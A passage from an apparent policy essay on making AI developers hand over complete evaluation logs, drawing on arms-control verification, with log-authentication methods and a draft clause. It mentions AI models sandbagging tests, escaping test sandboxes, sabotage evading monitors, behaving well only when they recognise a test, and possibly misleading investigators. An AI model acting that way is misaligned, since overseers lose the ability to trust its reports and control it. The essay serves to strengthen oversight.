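Even a complete log can contain false entries. A developer could run a weaker model and record its answers under the name of the stronger one. An evaluator can rerun the stated model on the same input, but the new output may not match even a true entry, because models usually generate text partly at random. Small rounding differences between chips can also change the text, even when the evaluator repeats the same random choices.

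*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem. The log includes the seed, the number that determines the random choices. The evaluator gives the recorded text to a trusted copy of the model and checks how often the copy would have chosen a different token. An honest record produces few differences. The method could recognise a model compressed to save computing power, a fairly subtle change, from 300 tokens of text. Given one genuine and one false record, it rated the false one as more suspicious more than 99.9% of the time. The only extra work for the developer is storing the seed, while the evaluator has to process the text again, which is faster than generating it.

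Another method stores a little information about the model's activations with each answer. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the size of the full activations for the small model in its example. In its experiments, the method detected changes to the model, the prompt and the numerical precision without error. The true error rate may not be zero, though, because by the rule of thumb above, 1,000 checks without an error would still be compatible with an error rate of 0.3%.

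Even a small false alarm rate matters when a log is long. At a rate of 0.1%, a check of 10,000 genuine records would flag about ten. A single flagged record is a reason to check again, but dozens from the same test would be much harder to explain as false alarms.

Both methods require a trusted copy of the model. If the model is secret, the evaluator would have to run the check on the developer's servers, preferably in a secure enclave. An enclave can also certify each answer as the model produces it, but it cannot certify old records. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that subtle substitutions, such as a compressed version of the same model, are hard to detect from text alone.

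None of these methods would have exposed the falsified tool results at OpenAI, because the stated model did write the text in those transcripts and the false results were part of its input. To catch them, an investigator needs a separate record of what the tools did.

### Privacy, trade secrets and cost

Most of the log described here raises few privacy problems, because safety tests do not usually involve customers. Customer conversations raise more, because they can include private matters such as medical questions. To learn how often a safeguard fails in real use, an evaluator can have the developer run an agreed search on the developer's own servers and return only the totals and a small sample from which software has removed names and other personal details.

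Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the developer promises not to store their prompts or the model's answers. The developer can still record when each run took place, which model and safeguards it used, and whether a monitor raised an alarm at the time. If something goes wrong, investigators would have to ask the customer for the content, so the contract could require customers who run powerful agents to keep their own logs for a period. A developer should not be able to put its own internal runs under such a contract, since that would give it an easy way to avoid logging them.

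People may also have a legal right to have their data deleted. A hash chain can allow for this if it links only fingerprints of the texts and the developer stores the texts elsewhere. The developer can then delete a conversation and record the gap and the reason for it, without breaking the chain. However, someone who correctly guesses a short deleted message can confirm the guess by calculating its fingerprint and comparing it with the one in the chain. The developer can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each message before calculating the fingerprint, and deleting the number along with the message.

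OpenAI's handling of trade secrets shows that an evaluator can see much more than it publishes. The company gave the investigators more than 1,000 transcripts that it said were unredacted. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 and had them paraphrase others. Thieves can still target the evaluator. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. Leaving the transcripts on the developer's machines and giving the evaluator only the fingerprints is safer.

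Transcripts are cheap to store. An agent's transcript of 5 million tokens, at about 4 bytes each, takes up 20 megabytes. Fifty thousand such transcripts would fill one terabyte, which costs about $20 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. A developer that recorded a trillion tokens a day would have about 1.5 petabytes after a year, and would then pay roughly $30,000 a month. Saved checkpoints and full activations take up much more space, so it makes sense to be more selective about those.

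Reading the log is far more expensive. Wijk and colleagues spent about $400,000 on AI computing in six days, most of it on agents that read transcripts for them. Those agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time, such as missing a large amount of data for a draft chart. The agents also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Using another developer's model for some of the reading would reduce that risk, as would having people read a random sample of transcripts in full.

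## How should a rule against concealment be written for AI developers?

A complete log helps an outside evaluator only if a rule entitles the evaluator to read it. Such a rule could be part of a contract, a code of practice or a law. Its drafters would face choices that the missile treaty negotiators also faced. The negotiators often chose one option at first and the other later, so the treaty record gives some idea of how each works in practice.

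### Intent, effect or a missing record

SALT banned only deliberate concealment, which led to years of argument over what the shelters on American silos were for. START dropped the word "deliberate". A rule for AI developers should also leave it out, because most evidence of a company's motives is in its staff's messages and memories.

If the rule banned concealment based on its effect rather than the developer's intent, the accuser would still have to prove harm, as the United States had to over Soviet encryption. An AI evaluator would have to show that a withheld transcript mattered without having read it. Under a rule like the one START set for tapes, the evaluator would only have to show that the developer had not supplied a record it owed.

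This treats an engineer whose script crashed the same as one who wiped a disk to hide a bad result. That would be unfair if every breach brought the same penalty, but whoever sets the penalty can consider intent. American federal courts do something similar with electronic evidence. If a party carelessly loses records it should have kept, the judge can order steps to repair the harm, but can presume the records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive the other side of them.

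### A list of data owed, with a ban behind it

A list makes a breach easy to recognise, as START showed, but a developer can also use it to work out what to design around. That was Sidney Graybeal's reason for keeping SALT vague. Nuclear inspections show how serious this problem can be. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the agency concentrated on the facilities that states had declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to declared ones and nearly succeeded. The inspectors found out only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

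A developer could similarly hand over every listed transcript while its model did the revealing part of its work in a format the list did not mention. The objection therefore holds if the list is the only rule. The IAEA responded by seeking wider powers to look for undeclared sites. The equivalent for AI is to add a general ban on any practice that denies an evaluator the evidence for a claim. Evaluators would have to argue about what the ban covers, but only for records the list had missed.

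The general ban should not copy the 1972 SALT wording, which requires proof of both intent and effect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, repeats that wording. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a halt to the most dangerous AI development, and "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification" would be banned. A government accused of hiding a data centre under a roof could still reply that it built the roof to keep out rain. The draft depends on this ban less than SALT did, because it also provides for declarations, inspectors in data centres and whistleblowers. It also mentions START's telemetry exchange as a model that some governments might follow.

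### Few exceptions, and narrow ones

If the rule lets developers withhold information whenever "appropriate", they can decide for themselves what to disclose. A short, closed list of exceptions is better, though drafters can't foresee every legitimate secret. Including "trade secrets" on that list would make it too broad, because almost everything inside an AI company could count as one.

START dealt with this by allowing no exceptions for some data, such as measurements of the missile's stages. A rule for AI could likewise name records that a developer may never withhold from the evaluator, such as the number of runs, their settings and their scores. The developer could mask reasoning text, but only passage by passage. Some developers would then have to show an evaluator settings they would rather keep private. That is a real drawback, but a score is almost useless as evidence without its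 settings, and the evaluator can sign a confidentiality agreement.

### The evaluator picks the sample

A developer that chooses which runs to show can leave out the worst ones every time, as a tester could under New START. The evaluator should therefore choose the runs. An evaluator can choose records without seeing them, which addresses an objection developers may raise about exposing their secrets to an outsider. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the RAND think tank, suggests that the inspected party hand over a fingerprint of each record. The inspector then picks fingerprints at random, and the inspected party keeps the matching records for later analysis.

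As with checks on a log, the developer should hand over all the fingerprints before the evaluator chooses its sample. A developer that learns during a run which queries are in the sample may be able to change what it records.

### Deadlock should cost the side that holds the data

Neither the Standing Consultative Commission nor its successor under START could impose a ruling, so the side that could better tolerate a deadlock had the advantage. START did not let either side convert a mobile launcher to fire a different missile until the joint commission had agreed on the procedures. The American analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists calls this "a de facto veto". Deadlock there worked against the side that wanted to convert a launcher, but in a dispute over missing telemetry it favoured the side withholding the data.

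The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, handles deadlock better. Any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the Convention's executive council vote to stop it. Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, if the two sides still disagree about the site's boundary 72 hours after the inspectors reach the site, the inspected state's proposed boundary applies. But the inspected state gains little by stalling, because within 108 hours of the inspectors entering the country it must still provide some access inside the area that the other state asked for.

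Scher and colleagues modelled their challenge inspections on the Convention but reversed this rule. Under their draft, an inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of itself.

For AI, an examiner whom neither side can remove should see the disputed record and decide by a deadline. It is hard to say who that would be, because few people have the expertise and many of them have worked for a developer or hope to. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body with government-approved standards that could take away an auditor's accreditation. They also want limits on moves between auditing and industry, and a chance for companies to correct factual errors. Such a body could appoint examiners, but it does not exist yet. Until it does, the best available examiner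 may be a retired judge with a technical adviser.

### What follows a refusal

The United States had almost no way to penalize Soviet encryption short of giving up the treaty. Baker and colleagues point out that a rule can make refusal to cooperate a breach in itself. They add that inspectors could presume that a party who refuses is hiding a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

The presumption is too harsh for a company that may be protecting a genuine secret. It would be fairer to presume only that the claim is unproven. A developer that says its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen, and withholds the transcripts, should not be allowed to call that claim verified. But nobody should conclude from the missing transcripts alone that the model is dangerous.

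Losing a label may not bother a developer that is about to release a popular product, so a regulator needs stronger measures. Baker and colleagues list several, in rising order of severity: a request for clarification, a closer investigation of the suspicious area, more intrusive methods, an emergency pause, and partial penalties. Partial penalties are meant to deter a party from committing one large violation in many small, ambiguous steps. The draft by Scher and colleagues is stricter, requiring owners to switch off their chips if inspectors cannot tell whether the chips are doing forbidden work.

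Most cases would probably end in a mild response. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows sanctions and referral to the UN Security Council, but the body that runs it has responded to shortfalls with measures ranging from informal clarification to technical assistance, according to UNIDIR (2023), the United Nations' disarmament research institute.

A regulator could decide when a gap deserves more than a phone call by adapting the American standard for treaties, which the Congressional Research Service describes as detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond. By that standard, a missing timestamp would rarely matter, but a missing week of transcripts from an unreleased model might, especially if the release is days away. The regulator should apply this test only when deciding how to respond, because including it in the definition of a breach would revive the argument over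 the word "impedes" in SALT II.

### The specification dilemma returns

An AI evaluator can face the dilemma that kept Washington from naming the telemetry it needed. Suppose an evaluator hides a fake password file in a test environment to see whether the model will steal it. If the evaluator then asks the developer for all transcripts that mention the file, the developer learns what the bait was. The developer could train the next model to leave such files alone, or the request could accidentally end up in training data.

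The developer has a similar problem when it explains a redaction. If it writes "We removed this passage because it shows that we reward the model for short reasoning", it reveals the secret the redaction was meant to protect. Hurel and colleagues describe the resulting stand-off, in which developers restrict access because they worry about security, and evaluators lack the information they need for their work.

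A standing list of records that every developer owes after every test lets the evaluator search for the password file in private, without requesting anything in particular. But developers may reasonably refuse to let 10,000 transcripts leave the building. The evaluator could then hide its real interest in a larger request, for instance by asking for 200 transcripts when it wants only 20. This works badly if the 20 have something obvious in common, such as the password file. If the file appears in 1% of all runs, about two of 200 randomly selected transcripts would contain it. The developer would find it in more than 20 and could guess what the evaluator was looking for.

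A list does not help with the developer's side of the dilemma, and someone would have to update it at least once a year.

A neutral party could help both sides keep their secrets. The evaluator would tell it the question, the developer would show it the records, and neither would learn what the other had disclosed. The IAEA's record is somewhat encouraging. It has held confidential information on nuclear plants since 1970, and Baker quotes its statement that nobody had substantiated a case of unauthorised disclosure. But that statement is decades old, and the agency had an interest in making it.

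An AI system might serve as the neutral party. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes an "Evaluation Bot" that works through sensitive data and outputs only a result that is safe to share. It rates the feasibility as medium and the time needed as one to four years. Both sides would have to trust the bot, but the companies best able to build a good one are the developers themselves. Even short answers can leak secrets, because 20 yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one item among about a million (2²⁰ = 1,048,576). The bot would therefore need a limit on the number of questions as well as on the length of its answers.

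Managed access, the method used in the Chemical Weapons Convention, best addresses the developer's need to protect secrets. The inspected state must allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to its constitutional rules on property and searches. It may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it may not use this right to hide a violation. If it grants less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern in another way, for example by lifting part of the cover on a machine or letting them look into a room from the doorway. It has to show that the machine isn't making chemical weapons, but it doesn't have to explain what the machine is for.

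Several of the Convention's methods have plausible equivalents in an AI evaluation:

| Chemical inspection | AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| The site covers sensitive equipment | The developer masks passages but leaves their place and length visible |
| Analysts test samples only for listed chemicals and what they break down into | Software searches the masked text only for agreed signs, such as remarks about being tested |
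| Inspectors choose a set share of the buildings to enter | The evaluator chooses a set share of the masked transcripts to read in full |
| In exceptional cases, only individual inspectors enter | One evaluator reads the text on the developer's premises |

The second row is the weakest because a model's output can express an intention to deceive in endless ways, and a search for agreed phrases will miss most of them. A chemical, by contrast, is either in the sample or not. A person would also have to read some of the masked text in full. The Convention's procedure has also had little testing. No state had requested a challenge inspection by 2021, so nobody knows how it would work against a government determined to cheat.

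These remedies work better together than alone. The evaluator does not have to reveal its questions if there is a list, managed access lets the developer keep its secrets unexplained, and the neutral party has to see only the records the two still dispute.

### A model clause

A clause that follows these choices might read:

> For each claim under evaluation, the developer shall give the evaluator every record on the agreed list, complete and readable, within ten business days. Withholding, losing, altering or summarising a listed record breaches this duty, whatever the reason. The developer may redact only personal data, security details and trade secrets. For each redaction, it shall state the location, length and reason, and offer other evidence for the same point. The same applies to anything it removes from the evaluator's report. The evaluator chooses all samples. An examiner whom neither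 side can remove shall see the originals and settle disputes within ten business days. Until the developer complies, the evaluator may report the gap publicly, and the developer may not present the claim as verified.

An annex would set out the general ban, the list, and the records that a developer may never shield. Three hypothetical cases show how the clause would work.

Suppose a developer runs 400 biology tests, reports low scores and gives the evaluator only summaries of the model's reasoning, saying that the raw text would reveal a training method. Under SALT II's wording, the evaluator would have to prove both intent and harm. The model clause lists raw reasoning, so providing only summaries is a breach. If the training method does appear in 12 of the transcripts, the developer can mask those passages but must hand over the other 388 transcripts whole. For the 12, it could let one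 evaluator read the originals on the developer's premises to check that the model had not planned to fail.

The clause works well here if the developer is honest about which 12. If it masks a remark about sandbagging and calls it a trade secret, the false claim can be caught only if the evaluator is suspicious enough to go to the examiner.

Suppose a developer claims that its model does not break out of its test environment. The developer ran 500 tests, but a routine clean-up deleted the records of 60 of them. In the other 440, the model stayed inside. The deletion breaches the rule even if nobody meant any harm, and the evaluator can publish the fact that the records are missing.

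How much the gap matters depends on why those 60 records disappeared. If they disappeared by chance, the remaining runs suggest an escape rate below about 0.7% (3 ÷ 440). But if the clean-up affected only containers that had behaved oddly, the model might have escaped in all 60, or 12% of the runs. The developer can repeat the 60 tests while the evaluator watches, which would be good evidence of how the model tends to behave, but not of what happened the first time. If the dispute is about an actual incident, nothing can replace the log. The clause is badly drafted for this case because it suspends the claim "until the developer complies", which is now impossible. A better version would let the examiner decide whether other evidence is good enough.

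An evaluator might find that a developer's monitoring software misses a certain kind of sabotage in 30% of trials, and describe how the sabotage evades detection. The developer might then remove the whole paragraph from the public report for security reasons. This concern is reasonable, because a description of the method could help an attacker, or a future model that reads the report in training. But removing the paragraph also hides the failure rate, which is embarrassing for the developer.

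After reading the paragraph, the examiner can keep the method secret and restore the figure. If the figure would help an attacker, the report could state only that the monitor fell short of the developer's own standard. Until the examiner decides, readers can see how long the missing passage is and that it was removed on security grounds, and the developer cannot cite the evaluation as proof that its monitoring works. This case is the hardest to settle in ten days because the examiner has to guess what an attacker could do with the figure.

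### Where the comparison fails

All of this assumes that a rule for rival states is relevant to companies and their evaluators. In a study of nuclear verification, Baker reached "qualified optimism" about AI treaties. The strongest verification system for each kind of nuclear treaty has had no known major failure, but few states tried to cheat under those systems, so they are partly untested. Baker thought AI verification could be made about as manageable as nuclear verification if researchers developed ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets, and if governments started with a modest system that they could strengthen later. The study, done mostly under contract to OpenAI, is about states and computer chips and has little on evaluators who want to read transcripts.

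One reason for caution about the telemetry precedent is that the chief American negotiator of New START did not think the treaty needed telemetry to confirm compliance. But test records matter more for AI models than telemetry did for missiles by 2010, because no one can open up a model and count its dangerous abilities as inspectors counted warheads.

Evaluators have an advantage with companies that they lack with states, because courts and regulators can compel companies. Neither superpower could send police into the other's missile factories, but a state can send them into factories on its own territory, even to carry out a treaty. Australia's law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention (Australian Government, 2014) provides for warrants and for managed access during inspections, and makes it an offence to interfere with monitoring equipment. Companies also have employees who can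 leave or report wrongdoing. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would cancel any contract term that stops people from reporting violations of it, and a national legislature could adopt the same provision without waiting for a treaty. But a government that uses a company's models for its own military may prefer to help with the concealment.

The evaluator is worse off because it has no satellites or antennas of its own. Baker and colleagues look for substitutes in the data centre, such as devices that tap the traffic between chips or measure how much power the chips use. They find plausible answers to every problem they identify, but much of the technology does not exist yet or has not been tested against a serious attempt to defeat it. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start sooner, though how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal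 those people are.

Reciprocity is also missing. Each superpower handed over its tapes partly to get the other's, but an evaluator has no comparable data to give a developer. The nearest equivalent is to bind all developers to the same list, so that complying doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage to a rival. Baker describes a precedent. When countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, the nuclear powers volunteered to have their own commercial plants inspected, which reportedly did a lot to ease the fear. A developer in a country without such a rule would still have an advantage over those bound by it.

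Findings about AI models also go out of date faster than missile test data did. A missile type stayed in service for years, so a recording that arrived two months after the flight was still useful. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when any of them stops being true. A dispute under the model clause could take 20 business days, so an evaluator might win access to an AI model's records only after the model has gone out of use.

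*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that arms control relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and that AI has no comparable way to detect harmful outcomes in advance. Research into the inner workings of models may eventually provide one, but its results are not yet conclusive enough for experts to agree on them. This objection applies more strongly to treaties that limit what models can do than to a rule requiring developers to hand over records, since anyone can check whether a file is missing. But the lack of such a method still limits what the records can prove. A model may have behaved well only because it recognised the test, in which case the developer could comply fully with the rule and hand over complete, genuine records that mislead both the developer and the evaluator.
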